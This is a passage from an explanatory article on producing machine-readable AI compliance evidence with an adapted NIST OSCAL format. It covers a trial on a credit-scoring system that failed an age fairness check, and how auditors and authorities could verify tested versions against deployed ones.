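Software could produce much of this evidence automatically whenever an agent changes. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a format from the US standards agency NIST that cloud companies use to document their security for the US government.

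In one system, a compliance officer writes a file that lists each check, its threshold, the reason for the threshold and the risk it addresses. The software runs the checks while developers train the model and records digital fingerprints of the data and the model. If a check fails, the software can stop the process and open a task to correct the problem.

They tried this on two systems, one of which scores credit applicants. That system passed four of its five checks and failed the one on age. The rate of favourable outcomes in the less favoured age group was 0.286 times that of the other group, below the threshold of 0.50. The developers then reduced the difference in outcomes between men and women, but the difference between age groups remained.

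Cilla Ugarte and colleagues complain that the evidence auditors receive is often six months old. Their method could help, because each run creates its own record. It would also make it harder to report a result from one version as if it came from another. The lead author works for the company behind the software, and the trial covered only evidence from before the sale. Monitoring and incident reports would need additional software.

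The trial also shows why someone needs to read such a file critically. The threshold was 0.50 for age and 0.80 for gender, so the same difference could pass one check and fail the other. The file has a field for justifying a threshold, but a program can check only that someone has filled it in. The paper reports a gender ratio of 0.818 in its main results, which passes, and 0.787 in a breakdown by group, which would fail. The figures may come from different stages or data, but an assessor would have to ask why they differ.

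Article 47 already requires a machine-readable declaration of conformity, but the declaration only states that the system complies. Thousands of automated test results could be equally uninformative if the provider chose easy tests and nobody acted on failures.

Automatic evidence gives behaviour more weight in the assessment when test results determine what the provider may do next. The recruitment company could set up its release software to block version 3.4 until it passes the comparison with version 3.3, and to check that the version on sale has the same fingerprint as the tested one. The supplier would still have to confirm the version of the rented model.

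An authority could then rerun 50 of the 1,140 recorded vacancies, chosen at random, on the version on sale for about €400. Fifty runs would be too few to confirm a failure rate of 2%, but they could show that the file described a different agent.
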